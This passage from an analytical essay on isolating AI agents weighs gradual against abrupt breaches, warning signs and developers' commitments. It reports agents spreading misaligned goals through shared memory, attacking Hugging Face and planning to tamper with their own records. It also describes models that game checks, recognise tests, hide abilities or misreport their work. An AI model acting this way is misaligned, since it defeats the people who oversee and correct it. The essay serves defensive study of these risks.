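In the arguments so far, the drive stays fixed while the barrier gets weaker. Mallen argues that the drive may change too. An agent might adopt a more ambitious goal by chance, because it receives an unusually ambitious task, or because covering up one failure leads it to cover up others. When the rewards it knew from training no longer apply, it might also consider what it is trying to achieve.

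Other copies could then pick up the goal from shared memory files, chat channels or code. Long-term goals are more likely to spread this way because they give an agent a reason to recruit others, which an agent that cares only about its current score usually lacks. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that long-term memory could turn an initially aligned model into one that consistently schemes.

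Such a goal might need to arise only once. If it appears in one run out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs before release has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a million runs in use would produce about ten cases. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen calls this kind of spread the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile behaviour, though still quite unlikely with current models. He cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of a trait spreading during use. He also thinks the absence of such spread so far is weak evidence that it won't happen, because the next model may be able to spread a goal when earlier ones could not.

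One objection is that training selects among motives much more intensely than a shared notebook does, so if training produced no ambitious goals, a few notes probably won't either. This is a reasonable argument that the problem will be rare, but a developer with a million runs could still encounter it, especially if agents in use face situations that never came up in training.

If Mallen is right, instance isolation is valuable even where context isolation is weak. Suppose ten agents out of 1,000 work out what their developer has hidden. If they can't communicate, ten agents may misbehave. If they can, and each initially recruits 1.5 others on average, the number could approach 600. Instance isolation only has to stop agents from passing on what they know. Resetting their memory helps for the same reason, as long as someone checks the handoff notes, which can pass on motives as well as facts.

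Isolation makes agents work together less well. Mallen likens splitting a project into small, separate assignments for different agents to bureaucracy in a human organisation. He expects companies to accept worse teamwork only after they have seen enough serious misbehaviour.

### What to do in either case

| Recommendation | If failure is gradual | If failure is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Patch leaks as they appear | Works if repairs keep pace with capability | Comes too late |
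| Begin retraining before the first breach | Leaves time to correct a poor fix | May be the only way to finish in time |
| Divide the fleet into separate groups | Slows the spread of a discovery | Limits how many agents it reaches |
| Try a new model on a few copies first | Gives an early reading | Catches jumps in single agents but may miss those in fleets |
| Give agents less to damage | Makes early lessons cheap | Makes the only lesson survivable |

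All but the first of these recommendations are useful either way. A developer with 1,000 agents could run them in 20 groups of 50 with no shared services, so that a discovery by one agent reaches at most the 49 others in its group. The groups have to be completely separate, because agents can use one overlooked connection as a message board.

Developers should also give each barrier an expiry date. Capability could be doubling twice as fast as assumed, so a repair that should last eight months may last only four, and the plan for replacing it should be ready by then. For early stopping on ordinary coding tasks, missing the date would do little harm, and a better model may make the barrier unnecessary anyway. For hard-to-check work, where Greenblatt expects the drive to persist, developers may never be able to remove the barrier safely. Agents doing that work should have access only to systems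 whose misuse the developer could tolerate.

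## Which warning signs would tell developers which case they are in?

Developers can best distinguish gradual decline from abrupt failure by putting successive models behind the same barrier and measuring ability and behaviour separately. If both rise slowly together, developers probably have time to respond. If ability keeps rising while behaviour stays the same, the agents may be approaching a threshold, and developers can learn little from a clean test record about when the agents will cross it.

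| What to measure | Suggests gradual decline | Suggests abrupt failure | How it can mislead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at guessing the hidden task from one part | Rises a few points per model, and behaviour changes with it | Jumps between models, or rises while behaviour stays flat | The question may prompt a guess the agent wouldn't otherwise make, or the agent may feign ignorance | Proposal |
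| Unwanted behaviour in isolated and full-context runs | Isolated rate creeps towards the full-context rate | Isolated rate stays near zero, then suddenly catches up | The gap also closes if the drive fades | Proposal, though OpenAI has made a looser comparison |
| How long each repair lasts | Each repair lasts a little less than the one before | Several long-lasting repairs, then one that fails within hours | A larger fleet finds flaws sooner | Proposal |
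| Whether failures are independent or copied | Failures scatter across tasks and groups | Failures cluster among agents that share a channel | Copies of one model can fail alike without contact | Used by Wijk and colleagues after the July attack |
| Near misses per 1,000 runs | Rise well before breaches do | Stay rare until breaches are common | Fall once agents start to succeed | One-off counts used; a regular rate is a proposal |

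### Reading the signs

Near misses are useful because they are more common than breaches at first. In the earlier example of a five-step barrier, a run counts as a near miss if the agent gets through three or four steps.

| Success at each step | Near misses per 1,000 runs | Breaches per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 2 |
| 50% | 94 | 31 |
| 70% | 175 | 168 |
| 90% | 139 | 590 |
| 95% | 84 | 774 |

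At 30% there are about ten near misses for every breach, so a developer would notice near misses much sooner than breaches. But between 70% and 90%, near misses fall while breaches more than triple, so a developer who tracked only near misses would think the barrier was getting stronger.

Small counts are also noisy. If a developer sees five near misses in 1,000 runs one month and ten in 1,000 the next, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a rise from 50 to 100 near misses with 10,000 runs each month.

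Developers also have to decide what to count. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's past failures with new safeguards in place, the safeguards missed a case in which the model tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI judged this low severity, but it is a near miss by the definition used here. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes a similar dispute over agents that took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026. OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover because it did not consider it a security incident, but later promised criteria for reporting such cases.

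In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misbehaviour. The first six include cases of models leaving instructions for future versions of themselves and of models using websites to communicate. OpenAI warns that these cases do not show how often misalignment occurs. It would also have to publish the number of runs it searched before readers could calculate a rate.

When developers compare isolated and full-context runs, the rate of misbehaviour in each matters more than the gap between them. Suppose an agent makes poor work look good in 40% of full-context runs and 2% of isolated ones, and the gap later shrinks from 38 points to 8. The rates might now be 40% and 32% because isolation is failing, or 10% and 2% because training has weakened the agent's drive to do this. OpenAI tested one misbehaviour with and without its public product's harness, but that comparison is looser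 because several things changed at once.

How long a repair lasts depends on how many agents are testing it. A repair that lasts 100 days against ten agents and one that lasts one day against 1,000 agents have both survived 1,000 agent-days. Counting in agent-days would make OpenAI's repairs easier to compare, although agents that are trying to get out test a barrier harder than agents working on spreadsheets.

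Failures that agents copy from each other are easiest to spot when the agents run in separate groups. Suppose 1,000 agents run in 20 groups of 50, and ten agents breach isolation. If the breaches were independent, about 12 groups would have none, six would have one and two would have more than one. Ten breaches in one group would point strongly to copying. If the breaches were spread across groups but all happened on the same task, the agents probably failed in the same way without any contact.

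Investigators could trace copying directly after the July attack. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face once a second agent reproduced the first agent's method and posted the result. A developer watching for copied failures could therefore treat the first successful reproduction as an alarm, without waiting for more agents to join in.

### What 300 clean tests prove

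If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be about 1%. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, that would mean about ten breaches.

Showing that even one breach is unlikely takes far more testing. To be 95% confident that 1,000 agents have at most a 5% chance of producing any breach, a developer needs about 58,000 runs without one. Anthropic's music-program run cost $124. At that price, the tests would cost about $7.2 million, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new model.

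The calculation assumes that every test adds new information. If the 300 tests are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and each scenario always gives the same result, the developer has only 30 independent results. The highest plausible rate is then 9.5%, or 95 breaches in the fleet. Real agents are less consistent than that, but repeated runs of one task still agree more often than chance would predict.

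Correlation also makes an average less reassuring. An average of ten breaches a day could mean about ten every day, or none for 99 days and then a breach by all 1,000 agents on the hundredth. The developer might be able to handle ten a day, but the second pattern gives no warning.

Clean results are even weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read records of GPT-5.2's work and judge whether each came from a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In the worst case, a model that recognised tests this well would behave perfectly whenever it recognised one. Only about three of the 300 clean results would then count, and the breach rate in ordinary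 use could be as high as 63%. This is an upper limit on the problem, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working.

The OpenAI researchers propose building tests from users' conversations with an earlier model. They remove the last answer from a conversation and have the new model write its own. On all three of their measures of evaluation awareness, these simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

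They used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and finalised the predictions before looking at the results. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, though it did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half.

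The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. This closely resembles apparent-success-seeking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they consider fixable.

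They also tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model simulating the tools' responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge was asked which of two sessions was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. This is promising for testing context isolation but less helpful for testing sandboxes, because a simulated tool is unlikely to contain the real tool's undiscovered flaws, like those that agents exploited in July.

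### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Even realistic tests will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from a small sample of prompts. The method measures how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and bases the estimate on how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger.

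For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 (10⁻³) chance, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, a developer who has not yet seen a failure could predict that the riskiest in 10,000 has a 3% chance (10⁻¹·⁵) and the riskiest in 100,000 has an 18% chance (10⁻⁰·⁷⁵).

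Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

The tests covered four Claude models and used prompts that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would produce such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

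A second experiment is closer to isolation. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Choosing an answer is also much easier to measure than hours of work with tools, because a developer might need hundreds of expensive runs of such work to estimate one small probability.

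The method can fail badly when the sample lacks a rare kind of input. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast the chance that a model's response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Isolation is particularly vulnerable to this problem. Suppose one task in 10,000 is impossible and also gives the agent a way to leave messages for others. A sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. Results from the sample may fit a trend line perfectly without showing how the agent would behave on those ten.

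Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small sample and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. They also try to keep the training from making the model riskier. But the rare kind of task still has to appear somewhere in the training set, so this doesn't help much with a channel that nobody has thought of.

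Developers can also search for rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find the prompts that produce the worst behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the worst 10% of prompts and a fifth of the final prompts cause the failure, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they tested it only on overlong and repetitive answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the estimated rates do not apply to ordinary use.

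To apply this to a barrier, a developer would need a score that rises before the breach, such as the number of steps completed. The developer would also be deliberately pushing agents towards breaches during the search, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

All of these methods forecast how one model will behave when it is used more widely. Developers can use them to predict that a fleet of agents will produce its first breach next week, but not that the next model will breach its isolation every time.

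### Bringing an ability out early

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast when future models would gain an ability that current models lack. They found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. By measuring how this threshold moves as the number of examples shrinks, they could estimate how capable a model would need to be to do the task with only the few examples in its prompt.

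They measured a model's general ability by its pretraining loss, *L*, which is lower when it predicts text better. Performance stays at a floor, *B*, until the loss falls below a starting point, *E*, and then rises in a straight line:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)ᵅ + *C*

The team fitted *A*, *B*, *k*, *α* and *C* to results from partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, these versions scored at or near chance on four standard benchmarks. The team then used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to check where the ability actually appeared, and the prediction was close on all four benchmarks.

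They also tested how early they could have made the prediction. On two benchmarks, it worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed for the ability to appear, and on the other two it needed models trained with about half. If the next generation used ten times as much computing power as the last, even the best of these forecasts would cover less than two-thirds of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

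A developer could adapt the method to context isolation by fine-tuning a model on subtasks paired with the projects they came from. If one model needs 10,000 examples to guess projects better than chance, its successor needs 1,000 and the next needs 100, a model that needs no examples may be close. The developer would have to keep the fine-tuned copies out of ordinary use, since they would be better at guessing the projects that isolation is meant to hide. A company like Cognition, which builds on another developer's model, may not be able to run this test.

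Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Chance also limits any forecast based on a model's size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes models of the same size that either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the random numbers used to start training. Larger models are more likely to succeed, but a developer who correctly forecast a 30% chance of a dangerous ability would still not know whether the model in training will have it.

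*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is more optimistic, but it also reports many failures. It covers 466 training runs of a simplified system that shows "grokking", in which a network abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Alarms based on one signal also went off for runs that only resembled those that grok. Forecasts tuned under one set of conditions were inaccurate under another, and one impressive early result failed a test specified in advance.

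The surviving method passed a blind test on language models by predicting when they would develop induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. To measure false alarms, the researchers included runs in which they had made the ability impossible to learn. Developers who monitor isolation could similarly include agents that have no hidden information to find. If a warning sign appears just as often for those agents, it isn't detecting breaches.

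### What developers have promised to do

A warning sign is useful only if somebody has to act on it. Developers increasingly discuss this obligation in terms of safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for isolation would have to include evidence that the barrier still holds against the current model.

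OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that the guidelines might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

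By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says the Hugging Face attack showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. During research, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. As more people gain access to the model, alignment and other controls become more important.

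A model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", so they have to decide for themselves how much evidence of a leak is too much.

Some of OpenAI's triggers are more concrete. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a system that stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For research workloads, the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But someone has to give the order, and nobody gave one after the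 alert of 27 June.

A model's capabilities can also trigger stricter safeguards. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra because it had determined that the models might have critical cyber capability, without waiting for a breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also extends risk assessment to some models used only internally, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight.

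None of these triggers is a breach rate at which OpenAI would stop relying on a barrier. Contact with the internet is a breach that has already happened, and a capability level applies to the model regardless of the barrier around it. A breach rate would be most useful between these two points, for instance when agents keep guessing the purpose of their tasks but haven't yet done anything harmful.

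OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging evidence that a regression found in testing can stop a launch before a serious incident. Besides exceeding its scope, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to comments by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal. But a test that compares a model only with its predecessor could miss a slow decline over many releases.

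In a set of hypothetical safety cases from 2024, Anthropic imagined a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, and might also be able to deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. If developers could not rule out these abilities, they would need a positive argument for safety, because a lack of observed failures would prove little. The safety cases were not commitments, but the same principle would suit isolation well.

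Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. It could require a developer with 1,000 agents to retire or replace a barrier unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that the breach rate is below 0.1%. That limit would allow at most one expected breach among the 1,000 agents, and showing that a barrier meets it would take about 3,000 independent runs without a breach for each new model. The rule should also name a person on duty who must stop the agents if the limit is exceeded, without needing anyone's permission.

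### An agent that hides what it knows

The hardest case is an agent that works out its situation and doesn't show it. In the July attack, by contrast, agents wrote openly in their reasoning about plans to tamper with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in such tampering. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer rather than people.

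An agent hiding its knowledge from people could give wrong answers when asked to guess its hidden task. It could also behave well in both isolated and full-context tests, and a careful one would produce few near misses. Jones and colleagues' forecasts would fail too, because they depend on the agent showing at least a small chance of misbehaving during tests.

Evidence outside the agent's control would survive. If an agent contacts another company's server, that company may have a record of it, as Hugging Face did in July, whatever the agent writes in its own transcript. Messages between supposedly separate agents must also pass through some shared system, so records of copied failures survive if the agents can't alter that system's logs. These records help developers detect failures of sandboxes and instance isolation, but they may not show that an agent has guessed the purpose of its task,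 since it can do that without contacting anything.

Fine-tuning might reveal an ability that the agent is hiding. A model that pretends it can't infer its task might start doing so openly after only a handful of examples, while a model that lacks the ability would need many more. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one that is already there, so quick improvement would be a reason to suspect that the agent was hiding the ability but wouldn't prove it.

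Signals inside the model might also remain useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that features of a model's activations can predict whether fine-tuning on a narrow task will make it misaligned more broadly. But detecting a single hidden guess is a different problem, and probes for evaluation awareness have often responded to the format of a prompt instead.

For context isolation, the best test may be to vary the hidden fact at random and see whether the agent's work changes with it. Before each job, a developer could randomly choose whether a person or only an automatic checker will judge the result, then set up the job accordingly without telling the agent which it is. Reviewers who don't know the choice would then grade all the work. If the work is consistently worse when only the checker will judge it, something in the setup is revealing the choice and the agent is using it.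 The test doesn't require the agent to admit anything. Like the proposed test of Cognition's token cap, it would take about 140 jobs in each group.

An agent waiting for a better opportunity would also pass this test, because no ordinary job would be worth the risk of getting caught. To measure how much damage such an agent might do, the developer could still give a team of people the same access in a copy of the system and ask them to cause as much harm as they can.
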